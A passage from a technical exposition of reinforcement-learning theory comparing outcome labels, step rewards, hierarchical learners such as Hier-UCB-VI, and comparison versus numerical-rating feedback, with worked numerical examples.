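2. *The guess.* The learner picks one of the vectors, a, and earns (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − b))/3.
3. *The second step.* The new state records the guess. Whatever the learner does next, it earns (1 − ⟨a, v⟩)/3.
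4. *The total.* The two ⟨a, v⟩ terms cancel, which leaves 2/3 + max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − b)/3.

With b = 2/3, the average total is 2/3 for every wrong guess and 7/9 for the right one. A learner that sees only totals can't tell whether one wrong guess is closer than another, so it has to try the vectors more or less one by one, and in 100 dimensions the construction allows about 640 million of them. With step rewards, the second reward alone gives a noisy measurement of ⟨a, v⟩ for each guess, and the learner can estimate v from these measurements. The number of episodes then grows only as d², up to logarithms and a factor for the required accuracy. For 100 dimensions, d² is 10,000.

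This does not contradict the positive result, because each policy can move to a state of its own, which makes C_cov at least N. The problem is contrived, since the second reward exactly cancels the information in the first. But its value is a sum of step rewards, so additivity alone does not make totals as good as step labels.

### When one failed step ruins the result

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how much more offline data a learner needs when it sees outcome labels instead of step rewards. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the value is their sum, a learner with noisy totals needs about H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories, and on some problems no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about H⁴/ε². The corresponding lower limit with step rewards is H³/ε², so outcome labels increase the number of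 trajectories needed by a factor of H.

For the 200-step essay that is a factor of 200, but labelling every step takes 200 judgements per essay instead of one. If a learner can reach the H³ limit, the two methods need about the same number of judgements in the worst case, and the main benefit of step labels is that they require fewer essays.

The fourth factor of H also depends on very noisy labels. In the problem that Ren and Xie use for their lower bound, the label is always either 0 or H and matches the true total only on average. In the essay example, the label's typical error would be about 100 points out of 200. If each step instead contributed an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example of sum feedback, the typical error would be about 14 points, and the same calculation would give H³.

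The picture changes when the result is a product of step results, so that it succeeds only if every step does:

$$R(\tau) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h, \qquad r_h \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Suppose a program has 10 steps, each with two options, exactly one of which is right. The dataset contains programs labeled pass or fail, each written by flipping a coin at every step. On average, one program in 1,024 passes.

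A fail rules out only the combination that failed and leaves the other 1,023 possible. It doesn't show which steps were wrong, because a program with nine right steps fails just like a program with none. Finding the right combination takes 10 bits of information, and the first label provides about 0.011 bits on average. After 100 programs, the chance that at least one has passed is only 9%, and it takes about 710 programs to reach an even chance.

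If the labeller marked each step right or wrong, one program would be enough, because wherever a step is wrong the other option is right. If the labeller reported only the number of right steps, a learner that could write its own programs would need at most 11, changing one step at a time and checking whether the number rose or fell.

Ren and Xie prove that no method avoids this problem. With coin-flip data, any learner needs at least 2^(H−2) labelled programs before it can guarantee an expected success rate within 1/8 of perfect. That is 256 programs for 10 steps, 262,144 for 20, and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 200. C_sa is only 2 in every case, so the data easily meet the coverage condition under which Jia and colleagues found totals sufficient.

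Coin-flip data are an extreme case. The table below assumes that steps succeed independently and gives the average number of attempts per pass.

| Chance that each step is right | Attempts per pass, 10 steps | Attempts per pass, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| 80% | 9 | about 5 billion |
| 90% | 3 | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Pass/fail labels can give useful information to a system that already solves a fair share of its tasks, but they are nearly worthless for a long task that the system almost never completes.

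Ren and Xie define a coefficient, κ, that measures how little the final result reveals about the individual steps. For any two candidate sets of step rewards, they divide the squared difference between the step rewards by the squared difference between the predicted results, and κ is the largest such ratio. When κ is large, two candidates can differ on the steps while predicting almost the same results. In the 10-step program, κ is at least 5,120. The number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially if κ and a similar coefficient for planning are moderate, the learner knows the rule that combines the steps, and that rule satisfies some regularity conditions.

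### Outputs whose value is not a sum

A contradiction between chapters also breaks the additive assumption. Suppose the third chapter of a novel says the heroine either is an only child or has a brother, and the ninth chapter either includes a visit from her brother or doesn't. Each version of each chapter is worth 10 points on its own. Three of the four combinations are consistent and worth 20 points. The fourth, in which her brother visits even though she is an only child, is contradictory and worth 15.

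If a learner has seen the totals for the three consistent books and assumes that chapter scores add up, it will conclude that both versions of each chapter are equally good. It will therefore predict 20 for the contradictory book. The same reasoning gave the right answer for essay BY because that essay's value was a sum.

Separate labels for each chapter do not fix this, because a labeller who reads only the ninth chapter misses the contradiction, as with the essay's arguments. If the state includes all the earlier text, the ninth chapter can lose the five points, and the chapter scores again add up to the book's score. But books with different third chapters then no longer share a state, which makes coverage much harder to achieve. Adding detail to the state therefore makes the additive assumption more accurate but the coverage assumption less plausible. A good compromise would be a summary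 that records whether the heroine has a brother and leaves out everything that no later chapter depends on. The theorems take the state as given, so somebody would have to design that summary.

Ren and Xie discuss other rules under which the result is not the sum of all the step rewards. Under one rule, the first step with a zero or negative reward ends the task, and later rewards do not count. In a 10-step task, an attempt that fails at the third step with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 gets a result of 1, the same as an attempt that makes slow progress to the end with ten rewards of 0.1. Under another rule, only the best step counts. If the last step always earns the highest possible reward, the result contains no information about the earlier steps, and κ is infinite.

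Even correct step labels can mislead a learner that adds them up. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. Its expected score is 99 out of 100, but all 100 steps are right only about 37% of the time. A system that gets everything right half the time and makes ten mistakes the other half has a lower expected score, 95, but succeeds more often. Training on the sum would favour the first system. When Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions, they avoided this problem by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Emadi suggests starting training with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards the product as the system improves.

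### Learning about steps from results

Some researchers generate step labels automatically, since a result can contain information about the steps. A program takes a partial solution, has a language model finish it many times, and counts how often the final answer is right. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) lists two such methods, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, among the cheaper extensions of human step labelling.

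Jia and colleagues show that the way the learner uses these estimates matters. Suppose two three-step routes lead to a solution. The model always earns 0.8 from route P. Route Q earns 1 only if the last step is right, which the model manages half the time. If the reward for each step is the expected final result after that step, the rewards add up to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 for P and 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 for Q with the right last step. Training would therefore favour P, even though a correct Q gives a better final result.

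Rewarding each step for its *advantage*, which is how much it raises the expected result compared with what the model would have done, fixes this. In this example, the advantages along a route add up to its final result minus the result expected at the start, so Q scores 0.2 higher than P. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, as rewards leads to the same best policy as using the true rewards.

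Another approach relies on the model's own reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that write a chain of thought before predicting whether a solution is correct, and are rewarded only for that prediction. If the predictions are accurate and not trivially easy, and the result depends closely on the steps, the chain of thought must contain information about which steps are correct. This link weakens when the steps determine the result less closely. For example, a student who reasons wrongly and then guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options will still be right a quarter of the time. A weak model may also fail to put the information it needs into faithful step-by-step reasoning.

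Final results also provide less information about steps further from the end. In Emadi's model, each later step shrinks the signal that distinguishes a good early step from a bad one by a constant factor, so the number of trajectories needed to assess a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In an example with 50 stages, 10,000 final tests and a factor of 0.85, the results can be used to assess only about the last 47 stages. With a factor of 0.90, they would reach back 72 stages, more than the whole process. Emadi notes that this setting falls outside the equivalence that Jia and colleagues prove, because coverage becomes exponentially worse as the horizon grows.

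Checking an intermediate step gives clearer information about the steps before it than the final result does. When every stage obscures the effects of earlier steps equally, evenly spaced checks are best in the worst case. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on their purpose. A step whose effect is barely detectable in the final result hardly changes the current system's success rate, although it may matter more once the later steps become reliable. If people want the reasoning itself to be sound, as Uesato and colleagues did, they need to check early steps even when the final answer is right.

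## Learning from numerical ratings of short pieces

The learners described so far use one policy for every step of an output. Yan and Lipton instead study a learner with a high-level policy that decides what each part should achieve and low-level policies that carry out the parts. They prove that such a learner can achieve sublinear regret when people give numerical ratings only to the parts, and not to the whole output or the plan. When people give comparisons instead of ratings, they sometimes have to judge the whole output or the plan as well.

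### The plan, the parts and the goals

An episode consists of H_h high-level choices, each followed by H_l low-level steps, so its full length is H = H_h·H_l. People can reliably judge at most max(H_h, H_l) steps. In the essay, H_h is 10 and H_l is 20, so this limit is 20 steps.

In state s, the high-level policy picks a high-level action a, such as "add an argument about cost". A *goal function* g, which people supply in advance, maps s and a to a goal state g(s, a), in this case the essay with the cost argument included. A low-level policy then has H_l steps to reach it. Yan and Lipton call the short decision problem of reaching one goal from one starting state a sub-MDP, or *sub-problem*.

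A low-level policy has to earn reward along the way, for instance by writing clear sentences, and end in the goal state. Yan and Lipton assume *goal-reachability*, meaning that in every sub-problem at least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The optimal low-level policy earns the most reward among those that always reach the goal. The optimal high-level policy chooses the best sequence of goals, given that optimal low-level policies carry them out. Regret compares the learner with this pair of policies, which may not produce the best possible essay.

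Goal-reachability is a mild assumption for a writer, because the sentence the writer chooses always appears on the page. It is a stronger assumption for a software agent that depends on other people's systems. If a website is down one day in a hundred, no policy is guaranteed to book a flight on it.

If the state contains all the text so far, as in the running example, the goal state is one exact text. Only one sequence of sentences leads to it, so the low-level policy can only learn to copy it. The model describes writing sensibly only if the state is a summary, such as a list of the arguments the essay has made, so that many different wordings reach the same goal. Guarantees for outcome supervision needed a similar summary.

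### Why the high-level problem keeps changing

The high-level policy has a decision problem with only ten steps. Its reward for choosing an argument is the total reward the low-level policy earns while writing that argument, and its next state is wherever the low-level policy stops. Both change as the low-level policy improves.

Suppose the learner writes statistical arguments badly at first and earns 6 points for each, compared with 10 for an anecdote. With practice, it could earn 16 for a statistical argument. A high-level policy that always chose the type with the highest average past rating would choose anecdotes, and the low-level policy would never get practice writing statistical arguments.

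Much of the earlier theory avoided this difficulty by holding the low-level policies fixed and letting the learner choose among them, as Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2024) point out in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*. Another approach is to learn to solve every sub-problem first and plan afterwards, but that wastes effort on arguments that no good essay would use. Yan and Lipton's algorithm learns both levels together and concentrates on the sub-problems that look most promising.

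### A bonus for reaching the goal

A low-level policy might earn a high rating for its own argument but leave the essay in a state from which nothing good can follow. To weigh these effects properly, it would need to know how much the rest of the essay could earn from each possible ending, and the learner does not know that yet. Yan and Lipton instead add a bonus, κ, for ending in the goal state:

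$$r_{l,h}(s',a') = r(s',a') + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}\{h = H_l \text{ and } s' = g(s,a)\}, \qquad \kappa = \max(C,\; 2H_hH_l).$$

In the essay, 2H_hH_l is 400 points, twice the score of a perfect essay. If the learner misses a goal, it may lose everything the remaining arguments could have earned, up to 200 points. When planning, it may also overestimate the value of the goal state by up to 200 points without overestimating the value of the state it actually reaches, so the analysis has to allow for a loss of up to 400 points per miss. With a bonus at least that large, a low-level learner that keeps its own regret small also keeps the loss from misses small.

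The constant C ensures that the best policy under the new reward always reaches the goal. It may need to be much larger than 400. Suppose one policy earns 2 points more than any policy that always reaches the goal, but misses the goal once in 1,000 attempts. It loses C/1,000 of the bonus on average, which outweighs the extra 2 points only if C exceeds 2,000. The learner needs a suitable value of C before it starts, and Yan and Lipton's regret bound assumes that C is at most proportional to H_hH_l.

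### How Hier-UCB-VI works

Yan and Lipton call their algorithm Hier-UCB-VI. It adapts UCB-VI, a standard algorithm that explores by assuming the best that its data allow. The learner starts by valuing every untried high-level action at H_hH_l, the highest possible return. In each episode it then does the following:

1. *Estimate the parts.* For each sub-problem it has tried, it computes an optimistic estimate U(s, a) of the reward that the optimal low-level policy would earn, leaving out the bonus κ.
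2. *Plan backwards.* Starting with the last argument, where no future reward remains, it sets

$$Q_i(s,a) = \min\left(H_hH_l,\; U(s,a) + V_{i+1}(g(s,a))\right), \qquad V_i(s) = \max_a Q_i(s,a).$$

3. *Act.* It picks the high-level action with the largest Q, runs the current low-level policy for H_l steps, and repeats this until the essay is finished.
4. *Collect ratings.* A person supplies the rewards for each argument's steps. A separate low-level learner uses them, together with the bonus, to improve the policy for that sub-problem. The algorithm also records their sum as the high-level reward.

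The planning formula assumes that the low-level policy always reaches its goal, so it uses g(s, a) as the next state. This assumption is false early in training but true of the optimal low-level policies. It means the algorithm doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities that keep changing.

The optimistic estimate U(s, a) takes more care. An average of past ratings is too low, because it includes clumsy early attempts. Yan and Lipton correct it with the low-level learner's own regret bound. Let π₁, …, πₙ be the policies that the learner used in its first n attempts at a sub-problem. The optimal policy π* always reaches the goal, so the regret in that sub-problem, with the bonus included, is

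$$R_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ r(\pi^*) - r(\pi_i) + \kappa \Pr(\pi_i \text{ misses the goal}) \right].$$

If theory guarantees that R_n is at most UB(R_n), rearranging gives

$$r(\pi^*) \le \text{average rating} + \frac{\text{UB}(R_n)}{n} - \kappa \times (\text{share of misses}) + \text{margin for chance}.$$

The right-hand side is U(s, a), and the margin for chance shrinks roughly as (κ + H_l)/√n.

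Suppose the learner has written one kind of argument a million times, with an average rating of 12 and a miss rate of 1%. Its regret bound is 5 million, or 5 points per attempt. The misses account for 400 × 0.01 = 4 of those 5 points. That leaves at most 1 point for better writing, so the optimal policy earns at most 13, plus about a point for chance. If this total is lower than the estimate for another kind of argument that would fit equally well, the learner will try that kind instead.

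### Why the losses add

With high probability, the algorithm's planned value is at least the value of the best hierarchical policy. Yan and Lipton prove this by working backwards from the last argument, using the facts that each estimate U is at least as high as the true optimum and that optimal low-level policies reach the planned goal states. The loss in any episode is therefore at most the gap between the planned value and the value of the policies the learner uses.

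Let Δ_h be that gap from argument h onwards. Yan and Lipton show that

$$\Delta_h \le \Delta_{h+1} + \rho_h + \gamma_h + \sigma_h + \zeta_h.$$

Each of the four added terms has its own source:

- ρ_h is the difference between the optimistic estimate for this argument and what the current low-level policy earns.
- γ_h is the future reward that the learner loses by missing the goal, measured by the true optimal values.
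- σ_h is the extra error from overestimating what would follow the goal.
- ζ_h is random variation that averages out to zero.

The later gap, Δ_{h+1}, has a coefficient of 1, so the ten local losses add up. If each argument inflated the later gap by 10%, a loss in the last argument would grow by a factor of about 2.4 by the time it reached the first.

The terms γ_h and σ_h are each at most H_hH_l times the chance of a miss. Their sum is at most κ times that chance, which is exactly the penalty for misses in the sub-problem's regret. The term ρ_h, summed over many attempts, accounts for the reward lost along the way.

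Yan and Lipton then group sub-problems into clusters. Two sub-problems belong to the same cluster if they have the same transitions and rewards once their states are matched up, like two identical rooms in a maze. If N_c is the number of times the learner attempts sub-problems in cluster c over K episodes, Theorem 1 states that

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\right] \le \tilde{O}\left( \sum_{c} \left[ \text{UB}(R_{N_c}) + H_hH_l\sqrt{N_c} \right] \right),$$

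where V* is the value of the best hierarchical policy under g, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. In words, the total regret is at most the sum of the regret bounds for the separate kinds of sub-problem, plus an allowance for chance. If every low-level learner has sublinear regret, so does the whole system.

Additive losses can still be large. The theorem treats every miss as though it could ruin the whole essay, including misses that would do little harm.

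### A worked example

To get a concrete bound, Yan and Lipton use UCB-VI as the low-level learner. For a sub-problem with S_l states and A actions, they take its regret after n attempts to be at most H_l^{3/2}√(S_l·A·n), again without constants and logarithms. With L clusters, the bound is largest when the learner visits all of them equally often, which gives

$$\left( H_l^{3/2}\sqrt{S_l A} + H_hH_l \right) \sqrt{L H_h K}.$$

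Suppose the essay has L = 50 kinds of sub-problem, each with 100 states and 4 actions. With constants and logarithms set to one, the terms are:

- For learning the sub-problems: 20^{3/2} × √400 × √500 × √K = 40,000√K.
- For chance: 200 × √500 × √K ≈ 4,472√K.

The average loss per essay is therefore at most about 44,472/√K, out of a maximum return of 200.

| Essays written (K) | Bound on the average loss | Share of the maximum return |
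|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 199 | 99% |
| 500,000 | 63 | 31% |
| 5 million | 20 | 10% |
| 500 million | 2 | 1% |

The bound is useless for roughly the first 50,000 essays, since no learner can lose more than 200 points per essay. Bringing the guaranteed loss down to 10% of that maximum takes about 5 million essays, for which people would have to rate 50 million arguments or a billion sentences.

These figures depend on the same 50 kinds of sub-problem recurring throughout the essays, and on the learner knowing which sub-problems are equivalent. If it doesn't know of any equivalences, every combination of starting state and high-level action is a separate cluster. The number of essays needed is proportional to the number of clusters, so 5,000 clusters would require about 500 million essays.

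### The bonus makes the bound larger

The calculation above uses the regret bound of UCB-VI for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so a 20-step sub-problem yields at most 20 points. But the low-level learner in Hier-UCB-VI also receives the bonus κ. With κ = 400, a sub-problem can yield up to 420 points. Yan and Lipton include the bonus in the regret summed in Theorem 1, but in their corollary they appear to use the UCB-VI bound without enlarging it to account for the bonus.

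Regret bounds normally grow with the range of the rewards. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* for an ordinary learner with one policy. The learner needs about SAH⁴/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy if every step can earn 1 point, but only about SAH²/ε² if the entire episode can earn at most 1. Reducing the largest possible return by a factor of H therefore reduces the number of episodes by a factor of H².

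If the regret in each sub-problem grows in proportion to its largest possible return, the bonus multiplies the 40,000√K term by 420/20 = 21. The total becomes about 844,000√K, and the number of essays needed for a 10% loss rises from 5 million to about 1.8 billion. A cruder correction, which divides every reward by 401, the largest reward possible in a single step, and then applies the usual bound, gives about 640 billion essays. Regret still grows as √K, so Theorem 1 and the claim of sublinear regret still hold.

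The correction does change what the bound implies about dividing up an output. In the uncorrected bound, if the length of the essay is fixed, the sub-problem term is proportional to H_l, so shorter parts seem to make learning faster. With the larger range, the same term is roughly

$$2H\sqrt{H \cdot S_l A L K},$$

which depends only on the full length H and the number and size of the sub-problems. Shorter parts then help only if they have fewer states or recur more often.

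The comparison with a single policy also changes. By the same formula, UCB-VI applied to the whole 200-step task has a regret of about 200√(200·S·A·K), where S is the number of states in the whole task. If the 50 kinds of sub-problem had no states in common and each occurred only once, S would be 5,000 and a 10% loss would take about 400 million essays, fewer than the 1.8 billion for the two-level learner. The two-level bound is better once the whole task has more than about 4.5 times as many states as the distinct sub-problems combined, as it would if each sub-problem recurred in five places.

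### Does bounded feedback require two levels?

Yan and Lipton's argument against training a single policy does not quite hold for numerical ratings. They argue that bounded feedback rules it out because nobody can reliably rate the policy's 200-step trajectory. But UCB-VI needs a reward for every step, and the value of the essay is the sum of those rewards. A person could therefore rate a single policy's essay 20 sentences at a time and give the learner all the feedback it needs.

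In practice, a complete argument is probably easier to judge than 20 sentences that begin halfway through one argument and end halfway through the next. The two-level learner produces pieces with natural boundaries and states a goal for each one, so the reader can check whether the piece meets it. In the model, people judge any sequence below the limit equally well, so neither advantage is included. The theorem therefore shows that a two-level learner can learn from ratings of short pieces, but it doesn't rule out that other learners can too.

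### Step-by-step ratings of everything

Rating every sentence numerically is demanding for people. But Theorem 1 applies to any low-level learner with a known regret bound, so one rating per argument could in principle be enough. When the transitions are known, Du and colleagues' E-LinUCB needs only a total per segment, and its regret after n attempts is about S_l·A·√(H_l·n). For the sizes in this example, that happens to equal the UCB-VI bound of 1,789√n. People would then give 50 million ratings instead of a billion. The bonus would also cause fewer problems, because a learner that knows the transitions can calculate which policies reach the goal. But E-LinUCB is too slow for all but small problems.

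Either way, someone rates every argument in every essay, so there are many ratings even though each covers only a short piece. Hier-UCB-VI has no rule for skipping an argument whose quality it can already predict, and it keeps collecting ratings after the low-level policies have become good.

### A learner as good as its goals

Yan and Lipton state that the learned policy is only as good as the goal function. They justify assuming a good one by noting that people already know how to divide up many large tasks. For example, writers make an outline before they expand it, and programmers break a main function into helper functions.

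Even a sensible goal function can exclude the best output. Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, find that the best policy for a similar two-level learner may be worse than the best ordinary policy, because the learner must finish each part it starts, even if another goal becomes more valuable midway. In the essay, a writer who discovers a stronger point in the twelfth sentence of an argument has to carry on with the weaker one. Hier-UCB-VI would count switching as a miss and withhold the 400-point bonus, even if switching improved the essay.

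As a partial remedy, Yan and Lipton suggest giving the learner several goal functions to choose from. One might organise an essay by argument, another by objection and reply, and a third by date. For each goal function, the learner adds the average regret bound to the average return so far, which gives an optimistic estimate of the best return that function allows. In the next episode, it uses the goal function with the highest estimate. This is the standard way to choose among options with unknown payoffs.

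This could require many essays. In the worked example, the optimistic estimate exceeds the average return by 44,472/√K points, where K now counts the essays written with that goal function. Ruling out a goal function whose best essays are 20 points worse could therefore take about 5 million essays, even without the correction for κ. The method also cannot discover a way of dividing the task that is not on the list. Yan and Lipton leave learning good goal functions to future research.

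### Other analyses of two-level learning

The idea of clusters comes from Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), who proved in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can benefit when a task contains many copies of the same sub-problem. Their regret bound replaces the total number of states, which appears in the bound for an ordinary learner of the same type, with the size of the largest sub-problem times the square root of the number of distinct kinds of sub-problem. For example, a building with 1,000 rooms of 100 positions each has 100,000 states. If the rooms come in only five types, this factor drops from 100,000 to 100 × √5 ≈ 224, about 450 times smaller.

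Wen and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the task divides into sub-problems and which of them are equivalent. The learner starts with a probability distribution over possible tasks and updates it after each episode. Their bound covers the learner's average regret over the initial distribution. Yan and Lipton need no such distribution, and their bound holds with high probability for each task. Their learner improves its low-level policies directly from observed rewards, whereas Wen and colleagues' learner computes its policies from a sampled model of the whole task.

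Wen and colleagues also had to account for the value of different endings. They use an *exit profile*, a list of values for leaving a sub-problem through each of its exits, and compute a low-level policy for each profile. If values between 0 and 200 are needed to the nearest 20 or so, a sub-problem with three exits takes up to about 1,000 profiles, and one with ten exits takes up to 10 billion. But if each deterministic policy always leaves by the same exit from a given start, one profile per exit is enough, with a value of H + 1 for that exit and zero for the others. Yan and Lipton's bonus has much the same form. They can use it when movement is random because goal-reachability guarantees that some policy still reaches the goal every time.

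Robert and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and proved a lower bound on the number of episodes that a two-level learner needs. Up to constants and logarithms, it is the larger of

$$\frac{S_l A_h A H_l^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{S_h A_h H_h^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where A_h is the number of goals and S_h the number of high-level states. With 50 goals and the other sizes from the essay example, the expression for the low level gives 20,000 episodes for a loss of 20 points. The corresponding part of Yan and Lipton's uncorrected bound gives 4 million, which is 200 times as many. The two settings differ in their details, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a better algorithm or a tighter proof could reduce the numbers considerably. Robert and colleagues also proposed a learning algorithm of their own, but, as Yan and Lipton note, without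 a guarantee.

*Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Drappo, Robert and colleagues, 2025) handles misses differently. It considers tasks that give 1 point for reaching a final goal and nothing else. Each low-level policy also earns 1 point for reaching its own goal, so its expected reward is its chance of success. The high-level learner can plan with an optimistic estimate of that chance, whereas Hier-UCB-VI assumes success. Because no sub-problem gives more than 1 point, a large bonus never inflates the regret. But the method cannot reward good work along the way, such as clear sentences in an argument that would reach its goal anyway.

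Jonsson and colleagues ask when learning both levels together is possible. They require that a low-level policy with nearly the best score in its sub-problem also end up in nearly the same places as the best policy, and earn nearly the same reward in the overall task. Without such a condition, improving the low-level policies need not improve performance on the overall task. For instance, if one ending gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.99, a low-level policy can score almost perfectly in its sub-problem and still finish in the wrong place every time. A large bonus for reaching a single goal state removes this near-tie.

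Their experiments also suggest that worst-case episode counts can overstate how many episodes a learner needs. They compared a two-level algorithm with a single-policy one in mazes of between 4 and 324 rooms. In the smaller mazes, the two-level algorithm needed more episodes than the single-policy one to certify that its policy was good enough, but fewer to find a good policy. The billions of essays in the worked example likewise come from a worst-case guarantee, and a real learner might need far fewer.

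In all the examples that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy their conditions, the optimal low-level policies end in one particular state with probability 1, much as goal-reachability requires. They conclude that either two-level learning is efficient only when each part has a definite goal, or researchers have yet to find the more general conditions under which it works.

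## What comparisons leave out that ratings supply

Hier-UCB-VI can learn to write a whole essay from ratings of its separate arguments. People often find it easier to choose the better of two arguments than to rate either one, but Yan and Lipton prove that comparisons of arguments are sometimes not enough to learn to write the whole essay. Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar conclusion about comparisons of chatbot answers. Other theorists have proved that comparisons are nearly as good as ratings. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about which items people may compare and what the learner knows about how people choose.

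### Choosing between goals

Suppose an essay consists of one argument, and the learner must choose between a statistical argument and an anecdote. The learner can write a careful or a hasty version of each. The reader's values could be those in either world below.

| Argument | Value in World 1 | Value in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, careful | 12 | 4 |
| Statistical, hasty | 11 | 3 |
| Anecdote, careful | 4 | 12 |
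| Anecdote, hasty | 3 | 11 |

If people compare only arguments of the same type, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they choose the careful version 73% of the time, for both types and in both worlds. The learner finds out that it should write carefully, but it can't find out which world it is in, however many of these comparisons it collects. If it settles on statistical arguments, it loses 8 points per essay in World 2, and if it settles on anecdotes, it loses the same amount in World 1. Choosing between them by coin toss would lose 4 points per essay on average in either world.

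Yan and Lipton's Proposition 1 generalizes this example. They give each of two goals a feature that equals 1 for every piece written for that goal and 0 for every other piece. The feature lists are [φ′, 1, 0] for one goal and [φ′, 0, 1] for the other. A comparison depends only on the difference between two feature lists. The last two entries of that difference are zero when both pieces have the same goal, so the weights on those entries never affect a label. Yan and Lipton set these weights to (0, C′) in one world and (C′, 0) in the other, so any deterministic learner loses C′ in one of the two worlds, however many labels it has. "Regret" here means the final policy's loss in one episode, not a sum over training.

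Ratings would settle the question quickly. If the error is about 4.5 points per argument, as in the earlier example of sum feedback, ten ratings of each type would measure the 8-point gap with a standard error of 2.

The proposition applies only if all the pieces for one goal share some fixed value. If relevance, evidence and clarity determined the whole reward, comparisons of varied statistical arguments would reveal all three weights, and the learner could use them to score anecdotes as well. How much the proposition matters in practice depends on how often readers value a type of argument for reasons that the shared features don't capture.

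The example also depends on people never comparing across goals. If they could compare a careful statistical argument with a careful anecdote, they would choose the statistical one 99.97% of the time in World 1 and 0.03% of the time in World 2, so one label would almost certainly identify the world. Bounded feedback does not rule out such a comparison, since each argument has only 20 sentences. Yan and Lipton are not entirely consistent about whether comparisons can cross sub-problems. Hier-REGIME, their algorithm for learning from comparisons, picks its pairs from all the sub-problems together, but their formula for fitting the rewards groups the comparisons by sub-problem. They do say that comparisons of parts are sufficient if they cover every difference between plans that the learner needs to measure.

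If a plan's reward is the sum of its arguments' rewards and every plan has ten arguments, comparisons across goals can in principle supply everything needed to rank the plans. They leave one constant unknown, but it is the same for every argument, so it adds equally to every plan. The constant would matter if the writer could stop after nine arguments, because comparing arguments does not show whether a tenth is worth adding. People may also struggle to compare arguments across goals, because an opening argument and a reply to an objection do different jobs, and it is hard to choose between them without knowing the rest of the essay.

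### Trading one prompt against another

Training that improves a language model's answers to some prompts can make its answers to others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a standard training run on comparisons. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started. Developers therefore have to choose between models that are each better on some prompts.

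Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof has four steps:

1. Two available models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to one, and model B gives the better answer to the other.
2. One possible developer cares more about A's prompt, and another cares more about B's. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better.
3. The labels record only which answer to a prompt is better, so both developers would produce the same dataset.
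4. Any algorithm picks the same model from the same dataset, so it picks the wrong one for one of the developers.

In one illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B is slightly better on two other prompts, by 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 in total.

The developer does not know how large the gap between two answers is. In Yan and Lipton's example, the learner can work out the gaps from the Bradley–Terry percentages, but it has to choose the goal itself and does not know how much each goal is worth. The developer does not have that problem because the users choose the prompts, so adding 50 points to every answer to one prompt would not change which model is best.

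Whitfill and Slocum argue that the percentage of labellers who prefer one chatbot answer to another doesn't show how much better it is. In their example, labellers would choose an answer without a spelling mistake nearly 100% of the time, and would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice about as often, although the second improvement matters far more. They add that real datasets usually contain just one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate a percentage. This second argument is weaker, because a reward model can pool many similar pairs.

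The theorem also covers only comparisons of answers to the same prompt. If people compared whole models, or bundles of answers to several prompts, their choices could reveal how they weigh one prompt against another. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two large models is better.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured the gaps directly by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. They gathered more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. A labeller gave a value of 6.34 on the study's scale to replacing a garbled error message with a full answer to a question about data structures. Switching to a slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" received a value of 0.13.

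They then compared two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to fit people's choices, while the cardinal version uses least squares to fit the model to the stated payments.

In a small experiment, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. The cardinal method selected a model the labeller considered at least as good as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the labeller had no preference. This is good evidence that the stated payments, though noisy, carried useful information about the trade-offs.

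Another experiment replaced the labellers with an existing reward model. The cardinal method reached a mean reward about 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But the numerical labels were exact, so the experiment shows what ratings could add if people made no errors.

The results with human labels and full training were more modest.

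| Measure | DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal method got no more pairs right overall, but it did better on the pairs that people cared about and worse on style, as expected of a method that gives large improvements more weight. The relative gain on Arena-Hard is over half, but the absolute gain is only 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost most of their contests.

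### Turning comparisons into rewards

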